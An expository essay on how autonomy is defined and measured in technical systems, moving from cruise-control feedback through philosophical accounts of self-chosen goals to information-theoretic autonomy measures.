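# Defining autonomy in technical systems: goals, uncertainty and human intervention

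## The terms a definition of autonomy needs

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability of a machine or program to do its work without outside direction. People apply the word to spacecraft, drones, cars, thermostats and software, but they agree on little beyond that rough meaning. Some authors call a system autonomous only if it chooses its own goals. Some ask only that it run without help, and others care how much can depart from the plan before the system fails at a goal somebody else set. Smithers, in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that artificial intelligence and robotics use the word weakly, because other terms already draw the same distinctions better, and in various ways, because no single concept underlies them. He contrasted this with how biology, philosophy and law use the word.

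### From city-states to steam engines

The Greek *autonomia* combines *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and was originally a political word. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a city-state had autonomy if it had the authority to make its own laws and run its own affairs, regardless of what foreign powers wanted. Ancient writers rarely applied the word to individuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* finds one apparent exception, the orator Dio of Prusa (c. 50–c. 120). Medieval philosophers paid little attention to the idea. Renaissance and early modern writers revived it for states and for churches that claimed independence from the Pope.

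Philosophers first properly applied the idea of autonomy to persons in the eighteenth century. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described moral freedom as obedience to a law one prescribes to oneself, though he did not use the word "autonomy". Immanuel Kant used the word to mean the capacity of a rational being's will to be a law to itself. On that view, someone who merely carries out another's orders, however skilfully, is not autonomous in doing so.

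*Autonomy*, a page by the roboticist Robin Murphy on Robotics Through Science Fiction, traces the machine sense of the word to the centrifugal governor of the steam engine. Two balls on a spinning shaft swing outward as the engine speeds up, and a linkage then closes the throttle, so the engine keeps its speed without an operator. Murphy calls this computational autonomy, the capability to perform a task independently, and separates it from political autonomy, the "you're not the boss of me" sense. She cites no early text that calls a governor autonomous, so the derivation is plausible but unproven. Whether or not it is right, the machine sense no longer includes making one's own laws, since an engineer chooses the speed and the governor only adjusts the throttle to maintain it.

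*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that some philosophers object to using the word "autonomy" for technical systems, because they think engineers blur it with automaticity. Both "autonomy" and "automaton" begin with the Greek for self, but the second half of "autonomy" means law, while the paper links the second half of "automaton" to movement. An autonomous being sets the rules for its own actions, whereas an automaton goes through motions that someone else programmed. The paper concedes that learning algorithms are more autonomous than a coffee machine.

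*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday senses of autonomy: self-sufficiency, as when the French call a person who can live independently *autonome*, and self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an "autonomous region". A machine can have one without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them, and a large team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have cost so much. It helps to distinguish what a system could do unaided (capable autonomy), what its owners permit it to do unaided (granted autonomy), and what it actually does unaided in use (exercised autonomy).

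### A cruise control on a hilly road

To judge a system's autonomy, an analyst first has to draw a boundary between the *system* and its *environment*. For a car on a hilly, windy road with the cruise control set to 65 miles per hour, the system might be the car, including its engine, its speedometer and the controller that moves the throttle. The environment is then everything else, including the road, the wind and the driver. The control engineer Panos Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), lets the position of the boundary depend on the goals under study. Moving the boundary can change how autonomous the system is judged to be. If the system includes the driver, it can cope with far more because it has the driver's skill.

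A *goal* is a condition the system is to bring about or maintain, whoever set it. For the cruise control, it is a steady speed of 65. An *uncertainty* is anything about the system or its environment that nobody knows in advance and that can affect whether the system reaches the goal. Antsaklis lists the slope, the road surface and gusts of wind outside the car, and a hot or cold engine and the car's age as uncertainties within it. Unknowns that cannot affect the goal do not count, so the designer of an autopilot ignores the cabin furnishings unless they change the aircraft's weight. *Intervention* is help or control from outside the system's boundary while the system is working, such as the driver pressing the accelerator when a hill is too steep for the cruise control.

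*Feedback* means choosing the next action based on the measured results of previous actions. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) describes a controller that measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle, and so compensates for slopes without being given any information about them.

A textbook chapter by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, puts numbers on the benefit. Its simplified car obeys the equation

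y = 10(u − 0.5w)

where y is the speed in miles per hour, u the throttle angle in degrees and w the steepness of the road in percent. One more degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of climb takes off 5. A controller without feedback, which engineers call open-loop, sets the throttle from the desired speed r alone, at u = r/10. The speed then comes out as r − 5w. On a level road the car does exactly 65. On a 1% climb it drops to 60 and on a 2% climb to 55, and the throttle never moves.

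Now let the controller use the speedometer and set u = 10(r − y), so that the throttle opens further the more the speed falls short. Solving the two equations together gives

y = (100r − 5w) / 101

The 1% climb, which slowed the car by 5 mph before, now slows it by about a twentieth of 1 mph. The car settles at 64.4 mph on level ground, slightly below the target, but designers can correct this by setting the target slightly high. Feedback also compensates for problems inside the car. If a cold engine gives 9 mph per degree of throttle where the designer assumed 10, the open-loop car does 58.5 mph on the flat, while the car with feedback loses less than a tenth of 1 mph. The controller doesn't need to identify the cause, because a hill, a headwind and a weak engine all produce the same shortfall on the speedometer, and it responds to each with the same rule.

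Too strong a response can make the car's speed unstable. The engine's power is also limited, so the driver has to step in on a steep enough hill.

If the designer knew the slope of every yard of the road, though, setting u = r/10 + 0.5w would cancel each hill exactly without a speedometer, and would hold 65 better than the feedback controller does. With a forecast of every gust and an exact model of the engine as well, the designer could plan the throttle position for each second of the trip in advance. This is why uncertainty matters so much to Antsaklis. He argues that if engineers had perfect knowledge of a system and its surroundings, they could program it ahead of time to do anything it is physically capable of. A music box plays its tune without help, but few people would call it autonomous, because there was never any uncertainty about the tune.

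Uncertainty therefore depends on what the designers know. If the car has a map that shows gradients, the hills are no longer an uncertainty, but the gusts still are. The textbook recommends using such advance knowledge whenever it is available. For instance, electricity demand follows a familiar daily cycle, so a power station can raise steam before the peak.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation means having a machine carry out a process that a person would otherwise do, but engineers commonly want autonomy to mean more than that. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the two by whether rules fixed in advance are enough. An automated process follows rules that its designers set for all the inputs they anticipated, and testers can usually try it on those inputs or a representative set. An autonomous system has a goal and some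 constraints, and nobody can write down the right action for every situation it will meet. For example, a driverless tractor has to till the field and stay out of the ditches, wherever they are. On this account, thermostats, autopilots and cruise controls are automation.

Fong (2018), a senior scientist at NASA, distinguishes automation from autonomy in a similar way in the briefing *Autonomous Systems*. He describes automation as lacking self-direction and needing commands, such as a pre-planned list of instructions. His example of autonomy is the Curiosity rover on Mars, which can drive from point to point using stereo cameras and a path it plans on board. He adds that a system can be automated without being autonomous, and that autonomy often relies on automation.

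Even a simple machine can be classified as either automated or autonomous. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, explain the distinction with a toaster. One that heats every kind of bread for the same time, and so burns some of it, is automated, while one that senses how brown the toast is falls on the autonomous side. A thermostat also senses and responds, but Hager and colleagues classify it as automation. Cruise control is just as hard to classify. Antsaklis (2011), in *The Quest for Autonomy Revisited*, counts an ordinary feedback controller as autonomous with respect to stability, up to a certain level of disturbance, but not an open-loop controller.

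The test of fixed rules is also weaker than it looks. The formula u = 10(r − y) is a fixed rule, yet it produces a different throttle angle for every hill. A driverless car's software is a fixed set of rules too once the car leaves the factory, unless it keeps learning on the road. The difference lies in how many situations the designers had to think through one by one, and that seems to be a matter of degree.

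Others object to calling such machines autonomous at all. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, avoids the word, partly because autonomy in law means the capacity for self-government, while even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users. Some American states do use the word in legislation, roughly for systems at SAE Level 3 and above, which do all of the driving while engaged. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) also recommends "automated driving", because the goals and rules come from outside the system.

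In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that competing definitions of autonomy had confused developers, acquisition officers, operators and commanders. Bradshaw and colleagues quote its conclusion that the attempt to define autonomy had led to "a waste of both time and money". The warning is fair, but people still have to make decisions that depend on the term. A designer must decide how far to let a machine act alone, without wasting its abilities or letting it into situations it can't handle. A buyer wants to know which roads or missions an "autonomous" vehicle will manage. Testers may have the hardest job, because nobody can list in advance all the conditions that a system built for the unexpected will face; Fong puts verification among NASA's top technical challenges. Regulators have to decide which vehicles a statute covers and who is responsible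 for the damage when one goes wrong.

### Four questions behind the definitions

Much of the disagreement about what autonomy means arises because authors answer different questions: who sets the system's goals, what determines its behaviour, how much human help it needs, or how wide a range of goals and conditions it can manage. Each question leads to a different assessment of how autonomous cruise control is.

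The car's goal comes from the driver, so anyone who reserves autonomy for systems that set their own goals won't call it autonomous. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the ability to choose means to someone else's goals weak autonomy, and the ability to define one's own goals and values strong autonomy, with a continuous spectrum between them. The objection in *AI Narrative Breakdown* and SAE's point about obeying users also concern who sets the goals. Neither contradicts an engineer who claims only that a car can cross town without help.

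A formula and the speedometer reading determine the throttle angle, so the road also affects it through the speedometer. Bradshaw and colleagues note that some researchers treat autonomy as independence from the physical environment or from a social group. Taken literally, that definition would make the open-loop controller more autonomous than the one with feedback, because its throttle angle doesn't change with the road, even though it is much worse at holding 65. Anyone who defines autonomy by the sources of behaviour therefore has to say which kinds of dependence make a system less autonomous.

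The cruise control needs no help on gentle slopes and some on steep ones. Several well-known scales rank systems by how much a person has to decide or do. A machine may need little help because it is capable or because the road is easy, and a count of interventions alone does not show which.

Antsaklis bases his own definition on the breadth of what a system can manage. A system is autonomous with respect to a stated set of goals and a stated set of uncertainties if it can reach all of those goals, despite those uncertainties, without outside help. An ordinary cruise control has one goal, to hold a set speed, and can handle a modest range of hills and winds. A version with a camera could detect a steep grade ahead and change gear early, so it would hold the same speed on more roads. It would be more autonomous in this sense, though the driver still chose the speed.

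## Autonomy as choosing one's own goals

Philosophers who say a cruise control isn't autonomous because the driver picks the speed need to explain what makes a goal an agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are really one's own. Most accounts of autonomy require both competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which means acting on desires that are in some sense one's own. Philosophers disagree mostly about authenticity, which gets less attention from engineers than competence does.

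### Kant's self-imposed law

Kant argues that anyone who chooses an action for a reason has to think of her will as free, meaning that nothing outside it decides for her. She also needs a law to guide her choice, and that law has to come from an act of her own will, because she wouldn't be free if it came from somewhere else. Kant then excludes any law whose content comes from the senses, desire or anything else that merely happens to be true of her. This leaves a law that requires everyone to act only on principles they could consistently will as universal law.

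Kantian autonomy requires an agent to reason about principles and adopt one that doesn't rest on what the agent happens to want. Someone who eats because she is hungry is following an appetite, which Kant does not count as self-legislation. A robot with an appetite for electricity would likewise be no closer to Kantian autonomy than a robot with a timer.

Critics object that Kant relies too much on reasoning. For example, parents owe their children affection as well as correct behaviour, and a theory that derives duties from rational self-legislation has trouble explaining why. Kant's account also covers only the moral law, which rarely guides choices such as whether to learn the piano. Philosophers use "personal autonomy" for self-government in any part of life, and accounts of it are easier to compare with what machines do.

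### Endorsed desires and planted ones

Harry Frankfurt's theory of 1971 applies to any desire, including selfish and trivial ones. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) gives a first-order desire the form "A wants to X", where X is an action, and a second-order desire the form "A wants to want to X". A second-order volition is stronger, because A wants the desire to be the one that moves her to act. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* illustrates the difference with Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats addicts. She might want to feel a craving for drugs to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take any.

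An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The desire for the drug moves him anyway, so he doesn't have the will he wants. A willing addict has no such conflict, and on a strict reading of this approach he governs himself even though he couldn't stop. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton". He was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his theory as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

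The standard objection concerns desires that somebody else has planted. Suppose a cult trains a recruit to want to serve its leader and to approve of that desire. Her desires match her second-order volitions, but the cult produced both. Asking whether she endorses that approval only starts a regress, since the cult could have shaped that attitude too. Frankfurt wrote, in a passage that Pomona College reproduces, that a person may feel unfree on realising that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance", but the recruit never realises this about her own desires.

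Gerald Dworkin's account deals with the recruit more directly. In its 1988 version, a person no longer has to identify with her desires, but she must be able to ask whether she does. Her reflection must also have what Dworkin calls procedural independence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains this as freedom from manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and unacceptable social conditioning. It is hard to say which conditioning is unacceptable, because parents and schools shape everyone's values. Some philosophers answer by examining how the person came to have her desires. Others hold that an action is never autonomous if outside causes fully determine it, which means that nobody is autonomous if the world is deterministic.

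The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes a person whose indoctrination has left her unable to question her attitudes as governed by her "programmers". A robot literally has programmers, and one of them could give it a crude version of Frankfurt's structure by writing one module that proposes goals and another that approves or vetoes them. This would probably not persuade many people that the robot governs itself, because the programmer wrote both modules. But anyone who denies that the robot is autonomous because of where its attitudes came from has to explain why a human upbringing is different. Dworkin would presumably answer that people can later question what they learned.

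### Haselager's argument about whose goal it is

Pim Haselager tried in 2005 to find a question that roboticists and philosophers could usefully argue about together. His argument, which the blog Institutional Robotics (2007) summarises, goes roughly like this:

1. Roboticists call an agent autonomous if it works under all reasonable conditions without a designer, operator or controller, and copes with unpredictable events. The less people intervene, the more autonomous it is.
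2. Many philosophers call an agent autonomous only if it acts on goals it has chosen.
3. Designers and programmers supply all of a robot's goals, so no robot is autonomous in the philosophers' sense, however well it works alone.
4. Arguing about free choice won't settle anything. Roboticists can safely ignore it, and some philosophers think that even adult humans have no real choices.
5. An agent can own a goal without having chosen it, if the goal matters to the agent's own success or failure.
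6. Goals belong to a robot when they arise from the continuing effort of its body and control system to maintain homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions such as energy within workable limits.
7. A robot that regulates its energy therefore has, in some way, a goal of its own, although it isn't free to ignore it.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which the example of hunger makes plausible. A person doesn't choose to be hungry, but her goal of eating is still plainly her own. The step also distinguishes the robot from the cruise control, because the controller keeps working as before if the car slows to 60, whereas the robot stops if its battery runs flat.

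Step 7 is less convincing. A designer decided that the robot should recharge, and a flat battery does the robot little harm, since someone can plug it in the next morning. It is hard to see why the failure is the robot's rather than its owner's. Haselager's remedy is for the designer to withdraw. In evolutionary robotics, variation and selection shape the robot's controller, and he suggests evolving the body along with it. But the researchers still decide what to select for.

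*Mechanicism and Autonomy* (2007) recommends a different biological model, allostasis, in which a body adjusts its internal conditions before a need arises. An allostatic robot might charge fully before a long trip instead of waiting for the battery to run low. This would help it keep operating, but the designer would still have chosen that goal.

### Systems that produce themselves

Living things can more plausibly be said to have their own goals because they continually build the body whose survival is at stake. *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) uses this fact to divide definitions of autonomy into two families. Behavioural autonomy is the ability to interact stably or flexibly with an environment, and a system can have it even if a designer decided what the system is and what counts as success. A system has constitutive autonomy if it produces and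 maintains itself as a distinct thing.

The second idea comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described living systems as autopoietic, or self-producing. Varela later generalised this to autonomous systems. He proposed that the processes in such a system form a network in which they depend on one another for their existence, and that the network makes the system a recognisable unit. In a bacterium, for instance, enzymes help make the membrane, and the membrane stops the enzymes from drifting away.

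Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, add that the processes must be precarious, so that each would tend to run down without the others. Most of a cell's chemistry soon stops outside the cell, for example, whereas a robot's arm can sit on a shelf for years. They argue that a robot whose designer fully specified it can only follow that design "like a laid down railtrack", no matter how adaptive it seems. Artificial autonomy is still possible, because engineers could provide suitable materials and conditions and let a system form itself. They also think some patterns of behaviour or social interaction could meet the definition, so they don't require metabolism.

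Froese and colleagues acknowledge that each family of definitions has a weakness. Behavioural definitions are so easy to satisfy that they risk making the word meaningless; Froese and colleagues quote one writer who counts both humans and thermostats as autonomous agents. The constitutive definition is more exact, but it excludes all current robots and most, if not all, artificial agents. They therefore treat behavioural and constitutive autonomy as separate dimensions. In 2007 they judged that artificial agents had become more behaviourally autonomous since the early 1990s, but that few researchers had worked on constitutive autonomy.

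Some researchers regard behavioural autonomy as a matter of degree, though they admit nobody has settled how to measure it. One possible measure is the time a system takes to return to its earlier state after a disturbance. Varela thought constitutive autonomy was all-or-nothing, because a system either produces itself or doesn't. Others grade it by how much a system contributes to its own persistence.

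*Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe et al., 2015) explains how the constitutive and behavioural dimensions of autonomy interact in living things. An animal must find food and avoid damage to keep its internal processes running, and it can do neither unless those processes keep its nerves and hormones in order. The paper defines autonomy in general as the degree to which the environment does not determine a system's behaviour, an idea that other researchers have turned into statistical measures. It also places goal-setting on the behavioural dimension, so a system can produce itself without choosing anything. Constitutive autonomy explains why some outcomes are good or bad for an organism, but it doesn't show that the organism chose its goals.

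### Generating goals from motivations

Computer scientists have tried to define goal-setting precisely enough to build it. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, wrote their definitions in Z, a specification language based on set theory. An object has a set of attributes and a set of actions it is capable of. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, which they represent as a set of attributes. In simplified form, the rest is

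Agent = Object, with goals ≠ { }

AutonomousAgent = Agent, with motivations ≠ { }

where { } is the empty set. An agent is thus any object with at least one goal, including a goal that someone else ascribes to it. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, and goes back to being an object when nobody is using it.

The cup's goal comes from the coffee drinker. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so Luck and d'Inverno conclude that some agents must generate their own. These agents generate goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead to goals but aren't goals themselves. Greed, for example, doesn't describe a particular state of the world, but it might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

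Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a robot that fits tyres on a production line and has motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of fitting tyres. When its power runs low, it may replace them with the goal of recharging, and when it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno call this robot autonomous. They treat autonomy as absolute, so an agent either has it or lacks it.

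*Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, a later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, gives a simple way to program motivations as triples (m, v, b), where m is the kind of motivation, v is its strength, and b is whether the strength is fixed. Suppose the robot's achievement motivation has a fixed strength of 0.6, its hunger equals 1 minus the battery's charge, and the stronger motivation determines what the robot does. At 70% charge, hunger is 0.3, so the robot fits tyres. Once the charge drops below 40%, hunger exceeds 0.6 and the robot generates the goal of recharging.

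A programmer could get the same behaviour from a single instruction that sends the robot to its charger when its charge falls below 40%. Luck and d'Inverno say that ordinary programs lack goal-generating motivations and so are agents without autonomy. Only the robot with motivations would then count as autonomous, although both behave identically, which is awkward for an all-or-nothing test. A defender could reply that the internal difference matters, because new motivations would combine with the old ones without a new rule for every situation. Even so, the agent in the later chapter selects the goals from a stored repository that would best satisfy its motivations. If a designer supplies the motivations and the repository, the agent generates goals only in the sense of selecting them.

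### A soldier, a bacterium, a robot and a program

The accounts lead to quite different conclusions about four simple cases. The program might be a coding assistant that has to fix a bug and writes its own list of steps: reproduce the error, find the faulty file, test the repair.

| What autonomy requires | Soldier under orders | Bacterium | Robot that seeks its charger | Program that writes its own subgoals |
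|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-imposed universal law (Kant) | Depends on why he obeys | No | No | No |
| Endorsed desires, free of manipulation (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Yes, if he endorses obeying and his training left him able to question it | No | No | No |
| Goals rooted in the body's stability (Haselager) | Yes for his bodily needs, doubtful for his orders | Yes | To some degree | No |
| Self-production (constitutive autonomy) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
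| Goals generated from motivations (Luck and d'Inverno) | Yes | Only if hunger or something like it counts as a motivation | Yes, if a motivation produces the goal | No |

The soldier example shows that following someone else's goal doesn't automatically remove autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a person who obeys a command relies on her own judgment that she should obey it. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe likewise hold that an autonomous agent can choose to submit to another's authority when this serves its interests. They contrast this with a man whose colleague knocks him unconscious and uses him as a hat stand, so that he serves the colleague's goal without having adopted it.

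Some philosophers deny that the soldier is autonomous, because they think a person who lives under severe constraint by others isn't autonomous even if she entered that life voluntarily. Critics usually reply that this view reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of. The case is also difficult for Haselager, because an order to attack may threaten the soldier's bodily stability. Yet a volunteer who risks his life for a cause seems to own that goal at least as much as he owns his hunger.

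A bacterium has no principles and endorses nothing, but it swims towards food and dies without it. It easily counts as autonomous only on accounts that separate owning a goal from choosing it. A robot that seeks its charger is harder to classify. It maintains a condition it needs to keep working, which is enough for Haselager, but it doesn't make its own battery or motors. Di Paolo and Iizuka mention "self-recharging" as one of the loose meanings roboticists give to "autonomous".

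The program does worst because every item on its list serves the goal that the user assigned. It chooses means, even if it writes them down as goals. Nothing in the task affects whether the program keeps running. Luck and d'Inverno allow that a software agent may be autonomous, depending on whether it can function independently of its users and modify its goals as circumstances change. A program would come closer to autonomy if it dropped the bug fix because a standing preference of its own outweighed it. Di Paolo and Iizuka are more sceptical. They modelled an agent that could issue instructions to itself, and concluded that adding such a function is a fragile way to model autonomy, which they think depends on how the whole system is organised.

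### High autonomy with somebody else's goals

Engineers and philosophers disagree most plainly about whether a system can be highly autonomous if it handles many assigned goals but sets none of its own. Antsaklis, whose main definition concerns reaching stated goals under uncertainty, would mostly say it can. Antsaklis (1998) writes in *Some Autonomous Thoughts on Autonomy* that autonomy without clearly identified goals is of no interest to anyone who wants to build useful systems.

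In the same piece, though, he suggests that a high degree of autonomy "would imply perhaps" that the system can adjust its own goals. His example is a future car that sets its own speed according to the conditions and the destination. It could also decide whether to follow another car, and slow down when its cameras detect a pedestrian about to cross.

This concession is small. Under ordinary cruise control, 65 miles per hour is the goal. In the future car, speed is a means of reaching the destination and hurting nobody, and people chose both of those goals. Whether the car "sets its own goals" therefore depends on whether the analyst counts speed as a goal. Engineers can give machines more freedom over intermediate goals without changing the final ones, so the real disagreement is about final goals.

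Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, calls the engineers' notion "oddly weak" for this reason. A self-driving car chooses how to act, but its purpose of driving safely and efficiently stays fixed. He reserves "full autonomy" for an agent that decides what its goal or principle of action will be. He reports that most writers on the long-term risks of AI think an artificial agent could never rationally do this. For example, an AI whose only final goal is to collect stamps can predict that it would collect fewer if it stopped caring about them, so by its own standard the change would be a mistake. Totschnig replies that this argument rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. An AI that developed a general understanding of the world and itself might change its final goal in the process, as people do. He claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone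 could build such a system today.

*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* adopts Totschnig's distinction, calling the two kinds weak and strong autonomy, and examines what a strongly autonomous system would need. In its scheme, a weakly autonomous system can perceive, remember, describe its situation and act, and it chooses actions using a function that evaluates this information. A strongly autonomous system can also rewrite that function. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, doesn't meet this requirement because designers specify the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward from examples of behaviour, but people typically use it to estimate human values, so it doesn't let the program revise its own.

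A program that can rewrite its own values also needs a standard for telling good revisions from bad ones, because changing values at random isn't self-government in any useful sense. If the designers supplied the standard, they still decide which revisions count as good. If the program can revise the standard too, it needs another to judge those revisions, and so on. Frankfurt's account of human desires faced the same regress. People still seem to govern themselves to some extent, so the regress doesn't prove that strong autonomy is impossible for machines, but it does suggest that a self-modification module would provide less autonomy than the term "strong autonomy" implies.

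Most buyers of autonomous systems don't want strong autonomy. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe favour the goal-generating definition in theory, but warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in systems that control tanks or missiles. They accept independence from others as a practical approximation to autonomy, partly because it comes in degrees. They think it hardly matters what engineers call the property, so long as systems are as robust and flexible as their users need.

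The word "autonomy" matters more to philosophers because they use it to decide how to treat people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects autonomy with moral and legal responsibility, and with the right not to have others interfere in one's life for one's own good. Being able to operate in a wide range of conditions is not grounds for either. A driverless taxi that can cross a city in rain, fog and heavy traffic can reasonably be called highly autonomous in the engineers' sense, even though the passenger picked the destination. But because the taxi didn't choose where to go, an operator who stops it isn't overruling its choice. A bacterium can cope with far less than the taxi, but it can be better or worse off depending on where it ends up.

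## Autonomy as behaviour determined by the system's own past

Researchers can estimate how far the environment determines a system's behaviour without knowing who set the system's goals or how often people helped it. They need only a record of the system's states and the environment's states over the same period. If the environment's states are enough to predict what the system does next, the environment appears to control the system. If adding the system's own past improves the prediction, the system appears to have some control over itself.

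### Uncertainty in bits

The *entropy* of a variable is an observer's average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, explain it with coins. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the formula gives 0.469 bits, because an observer who guesses heads is usually right.

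*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the observer knows Y. *Conditional mutual information* is how much Y adds for an observer who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, used this quantity for what they called a tentative measure of autonomy:

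Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

Sₙ and Eₙ are the states of the system and its environment at step n, and m is the number of earlier steps of the environment the observer takes into account. The score measures how much the system's present state improves the prediction of its next state for an observer who already knows what the environment has been doing.

A frost heater in a garage should come on when the air outside is cold. This one has a faulty switch, so each minute the heater stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and changes with probability 0.1, whatever the weather. In the long run it is on half the time, so an observer who knows only the weather has 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state. An observer who also knows the heater's current state has 0.469 bits. The heater's autonomy is the difference, 0.531 bits, and a longer weather record wouldn't change it.

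### Seth's G-autonomy

Anil Seth's measure applies a similar idea to quantities such as temperature or speed. It adapts Granger causality, a method from econometrics in which one variable "causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, instead considered whether a variable's past improves forecasts of itself, beyond what outside variables already provide. Vančo (2012), in *Quantification of causal interactions in complex systems*, sets out the version for a single variable X with outside variables Z. The analyst fits two linear forecasts:

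Xₜ = a · (past of Z) + εₜ

Xₜ = b · (past of Z) + c · (past of X) + ε′ₜ

where a, b and c are fitted coefficients and ε and ε′ are the forecasting errors. Then

G-autonomy = ln( var(ε) / var(ε′) )

Suppose forecasts of a room's temperature from the weather alone have an error variance of 4, and adding the room's own past temperatures cuts it to 1. The room's G-autonomy is the natural log of the ratio of these variances, ln 4, or about 1.39. If the past temperatures didn't improve the forecasts, the ratio would be 1 and the G-autonomy 0.

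The two measures are closely related. In *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed that Granger causality is equivalent to transfer entropy, an information-theoretic measure of influence, when the data follow a normal distribution. By the same arithmetic, the room's 1.39 corresponds to 1 bit of conditional mutual information. The measures can disagree when the relationships aren't linear.

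In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, Seth (2010) measured G-autonomy in a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it. This is some evidence that G-autonomy rises as agents get better at surviving, but simpler machines show that it doesn't always do so.

### Coin-flippers, clocks and working heaters

The table gives A₀ for five two-state systems. A₀ takes only the environment's current state into account. The weather is cold or mild at random each minute, with equal chances. For the lamp, the environment is a person who presses its button in half of the minutes, chosen at random.

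| System | What it does next | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given the environment and its own state | A₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | Shows heads or tails at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | Alternates between tick and tock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty heater | Stays as it is nine times in ten | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Working heater | Goes on after cold, off after mild | 0 | 0 | 0 |
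| Push-button lamp | Changes if someone presses the button | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The coin-flipper rightly scores zero. Its behaviour can't be predicted from its environment or from its own past, so unpredictability alone doesn't count as autonomy. The faulty heater's score is less reassuring. The heater is independent of the weather only because of a random fault, yet it scores above zero because it stays for a while in whatever state the fault left it. The measure therefore counts noise towards autonomy when the effects of that noise persist.

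The clock gets the highest score a two-state system can have. A twelve-hour clock with a second hand scores even higher, at 15.4 bits, because it has 43,200 positions. G-autonomy has the same problem in an extreme form, because a perfect clock's past predicts its behaviour without error, which makes the ratio infinite. Vančo's version assumes that the variables are partly random, which formally excludes a perfect clock, but a slightly irregular one would still score very highly.

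*Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems* (Bown and Martin, 2012) discusses a similar case, a tape player that carries on regardless of the musicians playing along with it. One way to exclude it is to deny autonomy to anything completely predictable. Bown and Martin quote a stricter condition from Bertschinger and colleagues, that an adaptive system must be capable of "pursuing different objectives in the same environment". They doubt that this would exclude every system that only appears autonomous, because a long and varied tape might be no more predictable than a real improviser.

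The heater scores zero when it works properly, because anyone who knows the weather can then predict what it will do without knowing its state. Cruise control has the same problem, since its throttle follows the hills. Measuring the car's speed instead doesn't help, because if the controller held exactly 65 miles per hour, the speed would have no entropy and there would be nothing to predict.

Trained agents show this effect too. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect food that appeared in the corners of a five-by-five grid. They defined the agent's state as the corner or corners it was heading for. When food rarely vanished before the agent arrived, the best policy was always to go after it. Once the agent had learned this policy, its own state gave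 no information about its next state that was not also available elsewhere.

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared 97 neural networks that had evolved to follow a path marked with turn signals. All of them completed every training path. Where each signal always had the same meaning, the networks scored close to 0 bits. Where the meanings changed between trials, they scored about 1 bit, which was probably their memory of which signal meant left. The networks were tiny, with at most four internal units, but they show that a system can succeed completely at its task with almost no autonomy on this measure.

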